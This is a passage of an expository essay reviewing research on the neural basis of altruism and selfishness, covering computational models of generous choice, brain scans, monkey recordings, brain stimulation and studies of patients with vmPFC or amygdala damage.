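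If he is less careful and decides when the total reaches 4 or −4, he accepts 29 per cent of the time. With thresholds of 2 and −2, he accepts half the time. He becomes more generous without caring more about his partner, because he stops before the noise cancels out. But if both his weights doubled, he would accept only about 2 per cent of the time at the original thresholds, because the noise would matter less.

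The welfare tradeoff ratio, *o* divided by *s*, is the same in all these cases. The ratio determined every choice in the toy model, which had no noise, but in this model a person's generosity also depends on how strongly he feels about money in general and how long he takes to decide.

Hutcherson and her colleagues fitted the model to half of each man's decisions and used it to predict the other half. The predictions correlated at 0.94 with how much each man gave and at 0.96 with how quickly he responded. The fitted weights averaged 0.006 for the men's own money and 0.001 for their partners', a ratio of about 0.17.

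### Generosity by mistake

A choice counts as an error in this model if the man picks the option that is worse by his own weights. For a mostly selfish person, most errors are generous. Suppose keeping the money is better by a man's own weights in 90 decisions out of 100, and he makes a mistake a tenth of the time, whichever option is better. He will give by mistake 9 times and keep the money by mistake once. He will also give on purpose 9 times, so half of his 18 generous choices are errors, compared with 1 of his 82 selfish ones. Hutcherson and colleagues estimated from the fitted weights that 49 per cent of the men's generous choices and 10 per cent of their selfish ones were errors.

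They tested this using a computer that carried out each decision with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise reversed it. A man who had given money away by mistake should be relieved when the computer reversed his decision. The researchers looked at the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which responds to good outcomes of many kinds. Its response to a reversal, relative to its response when the decision stood, was greater after generous choices than after selfish ones. The difference was larger in men whose generous choices were more likely to be errors according to the model (a correlation of 0.43).

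However, a man who gave deliberately, out of guilt, might react the same way. His conscience is clear because he chose to give, and the computer gave him the money anyway. The researchers adjusted for how much each person received, but this doesn't account for the pleasure of keeping money without having chosen to.

The estimate of 49 per cent also assumes that the model included everything the men cared about. The model fitted their choices less well when a proposal required them to sacrifice money, and a version whose weights depended on who would be paid more fitted better. If some of the men were trying to be fair, the simpler model would have counted part of their deliberate generosity as error. The model in *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* adds a third weight for fairness, which lowers a proposal's value in proportion to the gap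 between the two payments.

Noise in people's decisions probably accounts for some of their generosity, though perhaps less than half. This makes it harder to copy a person's kindness from her behaviour, because a machine with exactly her weights on her own and others' rewards, but less noise in its decisions, could be less generous than she is.

### Does giving require self-control?

The men took 2.30 seconds on average to make a generous choice and 2.13 seconds to make a selfish one. If separate altruistic and selfish systems compete, the delay could mean that the altruistic system needs time to override a selfish impulse. Other researchers have found that generous choices are faster and concluded that people are instinctively generous but become selfish when they reflect.

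The model can produce either result with one system. A mostly selfish man chooses generously mainly when the decision is close, and close decisions take longer. Generous choices should be quicker for a person who gives more weight to others, and the delay was indeed smaller in the more generous men. Shuster and Levy found a similar pattern with lying in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* (2020). People who often lied for money took longer to tell the truth, while more honest people took longer to lie.

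Some researchers have made the same kind of mistaken inference from brain scans. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, is often more active during generous choices, and they have taken this as a sign that it restrains selfishness. Hutcherson and colleagues also found more activity in the TPJ and the vmPFC during generous choices. But the difference disappeared in both regions once they controlled for how much the model predicted people would compare the options. Extra activity in the TPJ may mean only that the decision was difficult.

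The model also predicts that time pressure will make mostly selfish people more generous, because lower thresholds lead to more errors. But in a later experiment, reported in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, time pressure didn't consistently raise or lower generosity. Where people looked under time pressure predicted how their generosity changed. Someone who has time to read only one of two payments can hardly give the other its usual weight.

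### Separate signals for separate payoffs

The model has one running total, but it needs separate information about each person's payment. In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, rose with the man's own payment. Activity in the right TPJ and the precuneus, a region on the brain's inner surface towards the back of the head, rose with his partner's payment. Part of the vmPFC responded to both payments and tracked how much the man favoured the proposal overall. Hutcherson and her colleagues suggest that this part combines the two payments into a single value.

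The evidence for separate signals is stronger for the man's own payment than for his partner's. The ventral striatum responded more to his own payment, but no region responded more to his partner's by the researchers' main statistical standard. The right TPJ did so only by a more lenient standard.

Shuster and Levy also studied a conflict between a person's own interests and someone else's, but in a task where participants could lie. Each of the 28 participants sent messages telling another player which of four options to choose. A truthful message named the option best for the receiver, and a deceptive one named an option that paid the sender more and the receiver less. The other two options paid neither player, so a receiver who ignored the message would probably get nothing. Participants lied 45 per cent of the time on average. Most were more willing to lie when they stood to gain more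 and less willing when the receiver stood to lose more.

The scans, which covered 27 of the participants, again suggested separate signals. As the sender's potential profit rose, activity fell in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. As the receiver's potential loss rose, activity in the right TPJ fell, although it tended to rise in participants whose choices showed the most regard for the receiver. In the vmPFC, the researchers found no overall difference between responses to the two payoffs until they took each participant's priorities into account. The vmPFC responded more to the participant's own gain in selfish people and more to the receiver's loss in considerate people.

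Shuster and Levy conclude that at least two separate processes contribute to honesty. As further evidence, they note that sensitivity to one's own profit and sensitivity to the receiver's loss didn't correlate reliably across participants. The correlation was −0.2, but with 28 people the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2. The study could easily have missed a moderate tendency for greedier participants to be less considerate, or more considerate.

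Even if the two signals are completely separate, they may not be separate motives. Someone choosing a house considers its price and its size, and her brain presumably represents the two differently, but we wouldn't conclude that she has one module for saving money and another for getting more space. Hutcherson and her colleagues point out that non-social choices seem to work the same way, with different regions representing different features of an option and the vmPFC combining them. We would therefore expect the separate signals in these scans if one valuation process weighed everyone's interests.

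### What single neurons respond to

Brain scans can't separate the activity of neighbouring groups of cells, but researchers can record from individual cells in monkeys. *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex* (Chang, Gariépy and Platt, 2012) reports such recordings, made while one macaque chose whether juice went to itself, to another monkey or to neither. In such tasks, monkeys that can't have the juice themselves may choose to send it to the other monkey rather than to neither.

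The recordings came from the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, and from two neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, one inside a fold (the sulcus) and one on the ridge beside it (the gyrus). Chang (2013), in *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions*, sorts the cells by which outcomes they signalled:

| Cells | Juice to self | Juice to the other monkey | Juice to neither |
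|---|---|---|---|
| Most in the orbitofrontal cortex | yes | no | no |
| Most in the cingulate sulcus | no | yes | yes |
| Some in the cingulate gyrus | yes | no | no |
| Others in the cingulate gyrus | no | yes | no |
| Others in the cingulate gyrus | yes | yes | no |

The cells in the sulcus signalled that the monkey had missed out on juice, whether the other monkey got it or nobody did. *An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology* describes these cells, like the orbitofrontal cells, as signalling outcomes from the monkey's own point of view. Only the gyrus contained cells that distinguished juice for the other monkey from juice for nobody.

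In a scan, the gyrus would look like a single region that responds to juice for either monkey. But if researchers could silence only the cells that respond to the other monkey's juice, the monkey might become indifferent to its companion and still want juice for itself as much as before. Silencing the cells that respond to both monkeys' juice could affect both motives. The two accounts may therefore each be right about different cells, a fraction of a millimetre apart. Recordings alone can't show which of these cells influence the monkey's choices.

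A signal that another monkey has received juice also doesn't show how the first monkey feels about it, because the monkey needs this information whether it is pleased or annoyed. The same is true of the TPJ signal in people. Someone has to know what another person stands to lose whether they want to protect that person or hurt them.

### Working for someone else

In most of these experiments, being kind means giving up money or juice. Ruth's kindness to Tom also takes effort, which may work differently from giving something up. Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort* that the brain represents effort differently when someone else will benefit from it.

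Effort also affects how people respond to the reward that follows. Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while varying how hard people worked, how much money they could earn and who would get it. Exertion affected the later response to the reward differently depending on who received it, favouring rewards for oneself over rewards for other people.

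This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of a single valuation process, in which the helper compares the burden of her own effort with the weighted benefit to the other person. In that version, the burden shouldn't depend on who benefits. If an hour's work for Tom feels harder to Ruth than an hour's work for herself, or makes the result seem less worthwhile, then one weight on Tom's welfare can't describe all her choices. She could still have a single valuation process, but it would have to take into account more than each person's gains and losses and a single weight on Tom's welfare.

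### The same generous act from different motives

Ruth might drive Tom to hospital because she feels sorry for him or because he once did her a favour. In 2016, Grit Hein and colleagues tried to tell such motives apart in the brain. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* (Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues, 2022), a review Hein co-wrote, reports that empathy and reciprocity led people to help about equally often. Their behaviour therefore gave no clue to their motive, but the pattern of connectivity between brain regions did. Connectivity here means a statistical relation between the activity of different regions, which researchers use to estimate how one region influences another.

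If the difference lies in the connections, two motives could use the same regions and still be distinct. Deleting a region would then be a poor way to remove one motive, because the other depends on it too. But the brain activity could reflect what participants remember about the other person rather than their motive. This problem is hard to avoid in such experiments. To arouse empathy, researchers have to give people a reason to feel for someone, and to arouse reciprocity, they have to give them a favour to return, so participants in the two conditions differ in their memories as well as their motives.

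In *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, Kim and Kim (2021) tried to identify the motive behind lies that help both the liar and someone else. Their 36 participants reported which side of a screen had more dots, and could earn points only by giving the wrong answer. Each point would take ten seconds off an unpleasant noise that the participant, the next participant or both expected to hear later. The researchers trained a computer program to tell from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex whether a lie would help only the participant or only the other person. They then applied it to lies that would help both, and scored each participant by how closely the activity resembled the pattern for lies that would help only the participant.

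Participants with higher scores had more activity in the vmPFC and in a neighbouring region, partly because the scores came from activity in the same part of the brain. A more informative result is that people whose vmPFC activity more closely resembled the selfish pattern also told the mutually helpful lies faster. But the researchers had no independent way to find out why anyone lied, so they couldn't check whether the program was right. The program also scored every participant on a single scale from selfish to altruistic, so someone with two strong motives could have received the same score as someone with two weak ones.

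The electric shock study by FeldmanHall and colleagues gives some reason to measure such motives separately. People's general tendency to feel empathic concern was unrelated to their tendency to feel personal distress (a correlation of −0.03). Both feelings were associated with weaker shocks, and distress had about the same effect on the next choice whether a person's concern was high or low. The effects of concern and distress therefore seem to have been additive. But the study was small and could have missed a fairly large interaction. Participants could also leave at any time without losing their hourly pay, so those who stayed had an escape, like half of Elaine's observers.

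Larger reviews haven't found a single region for altruism. In *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, Orui, Inoue and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of brain activity or bodily responses such as heart rate, and describe a network spread over many regions. They looked for studies of altruistic motivation, which they define as an impetus to increase another person's welfare, and set apart those whose tasks were borderline or strategic. But they could classify studies only by their tasks, not by people's motives. They count Hutcherson's experiment as a study of core altruism, although Hutcherson estimated that about half of the generous choices in it were mistakes. In 39 of the 45 studies, the cost of helping was at least partly money, so this network may have as much to do with spending as with kindness.

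Pooling studies of giving doesn't solve this problem if the studies mix motives. Orui and colleagues note that Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn's influential 2019 meta-analysis of giving included both strategic and altruistic donations. Weiß and colleagues describe a more recent meta-analysis in which Shawn Rhoads and others grouped decisions by the features of the task and found three clusters, which they labelled altruistic, cooperative and concerned with equality. Only the altruistic cluster involved the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, regions that also respond to other people's pain.

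Even this difference could come from the tasks. Insula activity tends to appear in experiments where the participant sees someone suffer, and Hutcherson's team, who used only money, didn't find it. In another study that Weiß and colleagues describe, generous choices involved the TPJ and vmPFC when they gave the other person a gain, but the insula when they prevented a loss. The motive may have been the same in both cases. Weiß and his colleagues think egoistic and empathic helping probably rely on different networks, but they call the evidence inconclusive because most of it comes from comparing different experiments.

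### Changing the weight with electrical stimulation

Scans and recordings show which signals accompany a choice, but researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it affects the choice. Hu, Konovalov and Ruff (2023), in *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism*, found that the more closely fast electrical rhythms in frontal and parietal regions were synchronized, the more altruistic people were, mainly when they had less money than the other person. The frontal region seemed to process the other person's interests, and the parietal region to accumulate evidence for a choice.

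Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tried to cause this synchrony. Participants chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner while weak alternating currents passed through electrodes over both regions. In one condition, the currents alternated in step 72 times a second, which is in the gamma band. In another, they alternated 12 times a second, and in a sham condition participants received only brief bursts. Participants chose the more altruistic option 16 per cent of the time with the gamma currents, 14 per cent with the slower ones and 15 per cent with the sham.

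The increase was small, at one or two extra generous choices in a hundred, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. The reported p-values of about 0.03 are consistent with one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06. The researchers had predicted the direction from their earlier work, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the result needs replication.

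The researchers used a computational model of the choices to check whether the gamma currents had only made people's decisions more erratic, since that alone can make a selfish person more generous. They found that the currents increased the weight people gave to the other person's interests. Of these human experiments, this one comes closest to showing that researchers can change concern for others without changing the rest of the decision.

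It is less clear that synchrony caused the change. The slower currents were also in step, so synchrony alone isn't enough. But gamma stimulation of one region alone might have had the same effect. One useful comparison would be to stimulate both regions at the same frequency but out of step. The researchers avoided this because simulations suggested the electric fields might overlap and affect the area between the regions.

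The effect appeared specifically when participants had less than their partner under both options, a position in which people may feel envy as well as concern. If a participant's concern gives her partner's money a weight of 0.3 and her envy subtracts 0.2, her choices will reflect a net weight of 0.1. A current that raised this to 0.15 might have strengthened her concern or weakened her envy. Someone who wants to remove malice and keep kindness would need to know which happened, but her choices would be the same either way.

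### Inputs, connections and the final valuation

Based on these findings, a designer could try to remove a motive at three points. The first is the inputs, the signals about what each person stands to gain or lose. These are at least partly separate, most clearly in monkeys, where different cells respond to juice for different animals. But kindness and spite towards the same person need the same input. A machine with no information about other people's losses could be neither spiteful nor kind, and it would harm people without detecting it.

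The connections determine how much an input affects the choice and in which direction. Hein's study suggests that motives for helping may differ in their connections, and the stimulation experiment suggests that changing how regions interact can change the weight a person gives to someone else's interests. The connections are a more promising place to separate kindness from spite. A designer could use them to stop the welfare tradeoff ratio from falling below zero, but none of these experiments shows that the human brain has one connection for positive weights and another for negative ones.

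The final valuation looks the most widely shared, since the vmPFC responds to people's own gains, other people's gains and many rewards unrelated to other people. Weiß and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by William Harbaugh and others in which the ventral striatum responded when money went to a charity much as it did when participants received money themselves. The response was stronger when they gave voluntarily than when the transfer was compulsory. Weiß and colleagues would call giving selfish if people do it for this warm glow. But people usually feel good when they get what they want, even if they want someone else to be better off, so feeling good about giving doesn't show that they gave in order to feel good. If the vmPFC does combine everyone's interests, damage to it should disturb people's choices for themselves as well as for others.

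These experiments are least informative about spite. Hutcherson and colleagues estimated how much weight each man gave to his partner's money, and the lowest estimate was −0.003. If that man gave his own money the average weight, he would pay $10 to make his partner lose more than $20. But every proposal that cost him money also benefited his partner, so he never had the chance. His negative weight might reflect a wish to have more than his partner, or the estimate might just be imprecise. Experiments in which people pay to punish cheats come closer to testing spite, though someone who punishes a cheat may want to stop the cheating rather than see the cheat suffer.

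## Generosity after damage to the frontal lobe or the amygdala

Bleeding or disease sometimes destroys part of a person's vmPFC. Researchers can then test which motives remain, and whether the damage changes people's choices both for themselves and for others, as the scans suggest it should.

Most early studies of vmPFC damage described one patient or a group of fewer than ten, and their results conflicted. In games with money, some patients were less generous and less trustworthy than other people, but in another study, patients were more willing to cooperate with a group. A player who gives less to her partner in these games also keeps more for herself, so a stingy patient may care less about other people or more about money. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* by having people exert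 effort instead of giving up money.

### Squeezing for oneself or for a stranger

The study compared 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 40 healthy people of similar age. Most of the patients had survived bleeding around the brain at least two years earlier. Each participant squeezed a handgrip as hard as possible, then made 150 choices between resting and working. Resting earned one credit, while working earned two to ten, but only if the participant squeezed at 30 to 70 per cent of full strength for at least a second.

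On half the trials the credits went to the participant, and on the other half to an anonymous stranger. The credits were worth up to £5 to the participant, and the researchers said the same was true for the stranger. Participants had seen only the stranger's gloved hand waving from behind a door. The stranger was working with the experimenters, but no participant reported doubting that the choices affected another person. The two kinds of trial differed only in who benefited, so a patient's choices for herself showed how much she wanted credits and how much she minded squeezing.

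Effort makes a reward less attractive, which researchers call effort discounting. Lockwood and her colleagues compared 12 models of it, and in the best one the burden of a squeeze grows with the square of the effort:

value of working = credits − *K* × effort²

The parameter *K* measures how strongly effort reduces the value of a reward. Suppose the effort levels run from 2 for the lightest squeeze to 6 for the hardest, and a woman's *K* is 0.15. Eight credits at level 5 are worth 8 − 0.15 × 5² = 4.25 to her, so she works instead of resting for one credit. If her *K* were 0.3, the same offer would be worth only 0.5, and she would rest. The model has one *K* for a person's own credits and another for the stranger's. It also measures how consistently the person's choices follow these values.

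The toy model also produces a higher *K* for the stranger, a result that might otherwise suggest that people have a separate system for helping. Suppose the woman gives the stranger's credits a weight of 0.5 and dislikes squeezing equally no matter who benefits. The eight credits are worth 4 to her, and subtracting 3.75 for the squeeze leaves 0.25. The one credit the stranger gets if she rests is worth 0.5 to her, so she rests, just as she would with a *K* of 0.3. In this model, her *K* for herself divided by her *K* for the stranger is her welfare tradeoff ratio.

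### What vmPFC damage changed

All three groups discounted the stranger's credits more than their own. The gap was wider in patients with vmPFC damage than in either of the other groups (*P* = 0.002 for each comparison). The table compares the vmPFC patients with those who had damage elsewhere.

| Patients with vmPFC damage | When the stranger benefited | When they benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Credits earned | 24% fewer (*P* = 0.030) | no difference (*P* = 0.99) |
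| Odds of choosing work | 0.23 times as high (*P* = 0.029) | 1.01 times as high (*P* = 0.99) |
| Discounting, *K* | 2.18 times as high (*P* = 0.021) | 1.02 times as high (*P* = 0.94) |

Under the toy model, the damage roughly halved the weight that patients gave to a stranger's welfare and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. A lower weight shrinks the difference in value between working and resting for the stranger, so random noise should affect those choices more. People in all three groups did choose less consistently for the stranger. If vmPFC damage had halved the weight, it should have added to this inconsistency. It didn't noticeably do so, though the study may have been too small to show the effect.

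The patients were also less likely to finish work they had agreed to do for the stranger. When they chose to work, they squeezed hard enough 95 per cent of the time for themselves and 87 per cent of the time for the stranger. Healthy people succeeded about 97 per cent of the time for both. Weak hands can't explain the patients' difference, because they managed well when the credits were their own. The paper's abstract reports that they used less force for the stranger than both control groups did. In the detailed results, however, the patients' gap between force for themselves and force for the stranger was reliably larger than the gap in healthy people, but not reliably larger than the gap in the other control group.

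The claim that the patients' self-interest survived is also uncertain. The estimate of 1.02 for their own *K* is compatible with a true value from about half to about twice that of the patients with damage elsewhere. A Bayesian analysis found the data about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which by convention is just enough to count as evidence of no difference. The damage clearly affected the patients' choices for the stranger more than their choices for themselves, but it may have moderately affected both.

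As effort rose, acceptance fell less steeply among patients with vmPFC damage than among healthy people, whether they or the stranger benefited. Healthy people accepted 92 per cent of the easiest offers and 64 per cent of the hardest, while the patients accepted 81 and 63 per cent. Lockwood and colleagues describe this as lower sensitivity to effort, but the patients differed mainly in turning down more of the easy work. The difference in sensitivity between these patients and those with damage elsewhere could be due to chance. The prediction from the scans was partly right, since vmPFC damage does seem to alter how people choose for themselves.

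The damage may also have reduced kindness more than self-interest because kindness was weaker to begin with. Even healthy people valued the stranger's credits less than their own, and a damaged system might still respond to a strong incentive but not a weak one. Researchers could test this by offering people much smaller rewards for themselves, so that both motives started out equally weak.

### Opposite effects about a centimetre apart

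The researchers mapped which of the vmPFC's distinct areas mattered. For each point in the brain where at least five patients had damage, they compared those patients with the others. They first did this for 45 patients, including five whose damage lay higher in the frontal lobe. Patients with damage to the medial part of the vmPFC, on the inner surface of the brain, worked less for the stranger and more for themselves than the other patients did.

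A second analysis covered only the 25 patients with vmPFC damage and found the reverse for damage to the lateral part, further from the midline. Patients with lateral damage discounted the stranger's credits less than the other vmPFC patients did, and their own credits more.

Damage to either the frontal lobe or the amygdala shifted kindness and self-interest in opposite directions, much as if it had changed the balance between the patient's interests and the stranger's. If these motives were separate modules, losing one should weaken that motive and leave the other unchanged. So although the results look like a double dissociation, which would show the motives to be separate, they fit a mechanism that compares people's interests at least as well as they fit two independent motives.

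The lateral result is also less secure than the medial one. Every patient in the second analysis had vmPFC damage somewhere, so those without lateral damage probably had more medial damage, which reduces helping. Patients with lateral damage might have looked kind only because the comparison group helped unusually little. The researchers also searched for places where damage had most affected the gap between the scores for self and stranger, and then examined each score separately in those places. Such a search tends to pick out places where the two scores differ by chance.

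Patients with medial damage became less helpful, but the experiment gave them no chance to be spiteful, since resting still earned the stranger a credit and no option took anything away. The paper calls the effect "antisocial", which could suggest malice that the experiment did not test.

### Giving less to people who feel distant

The other lesions relevant to generosity are caused by Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that thickens the skin and makes the voice hoarse. In many patients it also slowly calcifies parts of the brain, especially the amygdala. Fourie (2020), in *Social and economic decision-making in Urbach-Wiethe Disease*, reports that nearly half of the known patients live in South Africa, where an early German settler probably introduced the mutation. In a group of women from Namaqualand, in the country's north-west, almost all the damage is in the basolateral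 amygdala on both sides of the brain, and the central-medial amygdala still responds normally in brain scans.

These women took part in a study of social discounting, the tendency to give less to people one feels less close to. Participants usually imagine a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them at 1 to a stranger at 100. *Social Discounting* reports that the amount people would forgo to give someone else $75 falls hyperbolically with this distance. The usual formula is

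amount forgone = *V* ÷ (1 + *k* × distance)

where *V* sets the overall level of generosity and *k* the rate at which it declines. Suppose Ruth has a *V* of $75 and a *k* of 0.05. She would forgo about $71 for her closest friend, $37.50 for an acquaintance at distance 20 and $12.50 for a stranger. With a *k* of 0.2, she would still forgo about $63 for her friend, but only $15 for the acquaintance and less than $4 for the stranger. She would seem almost as kind as before to those who knew her best.

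*Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the patients with 16 healthy people from similar backgrounds. Each participant named eight people at different social distances and decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. The patients gave less overall, and their giving declined more sharply with social distance. Differences in empathy, personality and social network size didn't explain the result, but five patients are too few to rule them out with much confidence.

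Kalenscher mentions in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that one patient, unlike the others, gave little even to her closest friend. She would have lowered the group's average, so the finding that the patients were less generous overall depends partly on her. The steeper decline with social distance probably doesn't, because someone who gives little to everybody can't give much less to distant people.

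Kalenscher and colleagues conclude that people need the basolateral amygdala to resolve conflicts between selfish and altruistic motives. The damage didn't eliminate the patients' generosity, since they still gave generously to those closest to them. But the study had a flaw that Lockwood's team avoided, because the patients gave out of their own money. They may have cared less about distant people, or they may have wanted the money more and made an exception for their friends.

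### The trust game

Twelve years earlier, women from the same small group had seemed unusually generous. Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013), in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, had three patients and 12 matched controls play a single round of a trust game. The player decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the stranger can return some of the money or keep it all. The patients sent nearly twice as much as the controls.

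A taste for risk and the hope of a better return don't seem to explain why the patients sent more money. In a lottery they were, if anything, slightly more cautious than the controls, and they expected no more money back. They also judged the trustworthiness of faces much as the controls did, and couldn't explain why they had sent so much. Van Honk and colleagues concluded that the patients were acting altruistically. In rodents, the basolateral amygdala supports calculated behaviour and restrains the more impulsive central-medial part. On this account, the patients had lost some of their selfish calculation and acted on a generous impulse.

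*The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning* (Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2019) tested five of the women and 17 controls in a longer version of the game, and this generosity didn't reappear. Each player had 10 units per round and played 52 rounds with two partners, one of whom returned money fairly while the other exploited her. The controls sent an average of 7.5 units to the fair partner and 4.1 to the selfish one, while the patients sent 5.3 and 5.2. The patients failed to adjust to how their partners treated them. Someone who saw only their dealings with the selfish partner could easily have mistaken this for kindness.

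Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that players in a repeated game think about their reputation from the first round, which would have hidden the generosity seen in 2013. That might reconcile the results of the two trust games. It doesn't explain why the patients were also less generous when they simply divided money, since that task involved no repeated exchanges with a partner.

Kalenscher's broader explanation is that the basolateral amygdala helps people apply what they know about a social situation, and that without it they fall back on simple defaults. In the trust game, the default is to assume that others are trustworthy. When dividing money, it is to keep as much as possible unless the recipient is someone very close to them. As further evidence, he cites *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022), a study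 in which patients presented with moral dilemmas refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. They might have been following a fixed rule against harming anyone.

The patients in the 2013 study did not expect strangers to be trustworthy, since they predicted returns as low as the controls did. Kalenscher would therefore have to say that they acted on a default they didn't believe. Rosenberger's results make this more plausible. Her patients tended to rate the fair partner as more trustworthy, but their ratings had no detectable connection with how much they sent. But an explanation that allows a different default for each task can fit almost any result, unless someone works out the defaults in advance.

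Alternatively, the damage may have changed what the patients were trying to achieve. Doppelhofer, Hurlemann and colleagues (2021), in *Social motives in a patient with bilateral selective amygdala lesions*, found that one patient was as prosocial as healthy people but preferred to increase the total that she and the other person received, whereas prosocial people can also aim to make the shares equal. Someone with her priorities would send a lot in a trust game, where the money sent is multiplied, and might see less point in sharing a fixed sum with a stranger. This would explain the results of 2013 and 2025, but it would also predict large transfers in Rosenberger's game, where the money tripled.

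The generosity observed in 2013 may not have been altruistic. People with vmPFC damage were also unusually trusting in *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, which suggests that they failed to anticipate how bad betrayal would feel. An earlier study found no such difference, perhaps because patients could only choose whether to trust. If amygdala damage has the same effect, a patient could expect the same return as anyone else but send more because the prospect of betrayal bothers her less. In a raffle with real money, Rosenberger's patients learned to buy more tickets for the box that paid off but didn't learn to avoid the box that lost them money, so they seem to react less to bad outcomes.

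The 2013 study had three patients, so chance or the particular women who took part could also explain much of its result. The later studies had only five, but they give little reason to think that basolateral damage makes people kinder in general.

### The missing patient

Given the 2025 result, damage to either the vmPFC or the basolateral amygdala appears to make people less generous to strangers, at least when they can't expect anything in return. This undermines the double dissociation that the 2013 result might have supported, in which vmPFC damage would reduce concern for others and spare self-interest, while basolateral amygdala damage would do the opposite.

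The evidence lacks a patient who has lost self-interest but kept her concern for others. In the squeezing task, she would turn down work that benefited herself but accept the usual amount of work for the stranger. Her *K* would be higher than normal for her own credits and normal for the stranger's. Apathy alone couldn't explain this pattern, because an apathetic patient would choose rest no matter who benefited. The patients with lateral vmPFC damage come closest, but their *K* for the stranger also changed, and they were compared only with other vmPFC patients.

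Fourie found a different asymmetry in six women with Urbach-Wiethe disease and 20 controls, who learned by trial and error to win money or avoid losing it. When they played for themselves, the controls made more correct choices with gains than with losses, while the patients did about equally well with both. When they played for someone else, the two groups didn't differ reliably. Fourie therefore detected an effect of the damage only in choices for oneself, though a sample of six could easily have missed a similar change in choices for others. The patients still wanted money for themselves, but they had lost a bias in how they learned to get it.

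Even a convincing case of lost self-interest wouldn't prove that the motives are separate modules, since two patients who differ in a single weight can also produce a double dissociation. Such a case would still matter to anyone who hopes to copy human kindness without human selfishness, because it would show that people can lose self-interest and stay kind. The vmPFC study shows the reverse, that people can lose much of their kindness while keeping most of their self-interest.

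### Boundaries and timing

The lesions in Lockwood's patients averaged about 3 cubic centimetres but ranged from 0.02 to 10, and many crossed between areas. The borders between areas also vary from person to person, so Lockwood and her colleagues don't claim to have found a sharp dividing line. Larger samples would help and are feasible. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence and temporal discounting* describes a study of 33 patients with damage to the medial frontal lobe.

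The extent of amygdala damage in Urbach-Wiethe disease varies between patients. In the German twins described in *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, the disease has calcified the whole basolateral amygdala and most of the rest of the amygdala. Results from such patients can't simply be combined with those from the South African group in Namaqualand, because losing the central-medial part as well could cancel or reverse an effect. Researchers also excluded people with psychiatric illness, epilepsy or substance abuse from the South African group. This avoided several confounds, but it may also have excluded people whose social behaviour the disease had affected most.

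A lesion can change brain regions that it doesn't touch. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* reports that five patients with basolateral damage had more activity than controls in parts of the medial frontal lobe, including its lower part, while they looked at threatening figures. An unusual choice by one of these women might therefore come from her frontal lobe, which has had years to adapt. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) raised a related doubt in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*. Their two patients showed the usual bias when choices were described as gains or losses, although scans had linked this bias to the amygdala. Talmi and colleagues concluded that either the amygdala doesn't cause the bias or the patients' disease isn't a pure model of amygdala damage.

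The age at which the damage began also matters, and nobody knows it exactly for these women. The mutation is present from conception, but the calcification spreads with age. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease ...*, describe a man of 19 who had the disease but no significant calcification in his brain. If the damage starts early, other regions may take over some of the amygdala's functions, so a patient may seem less impaired than an adult who lost the same tissue suddenly.

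Damage can also do more harm when it happens early. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* contrasts a woman whose amygdala damage began very early, and who can't recognise fear in faces, with patients whose damage came later in life and who recognise it normally. One interpretation is that people need the amygdala to learn what fear looks like, but not to remember it. Kindness could work the same way, in which case an adult who lost her basolateral amygdala would stay kind, but a child without one might never become kind. A machine built without some human drive would be like the child, because it would have lacked that drive from the start.

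## Psychopathy and the search for a missing moral mechanism

A child who wanted things for herself as much as other children do, but never developed concern for other people, might grow up to look like a psychopath. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, little remorse, superficial charm and poor self-control. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* reports that about 1 per cent of people have strong psychopathic traits. Psychopaths are much more common in prison. *Psychopathy to Altruism* (Sonne and Gash, 2018) gives estimates of 16 per cent of male prisoners in the United States and about 8 per cent in England and Wales.

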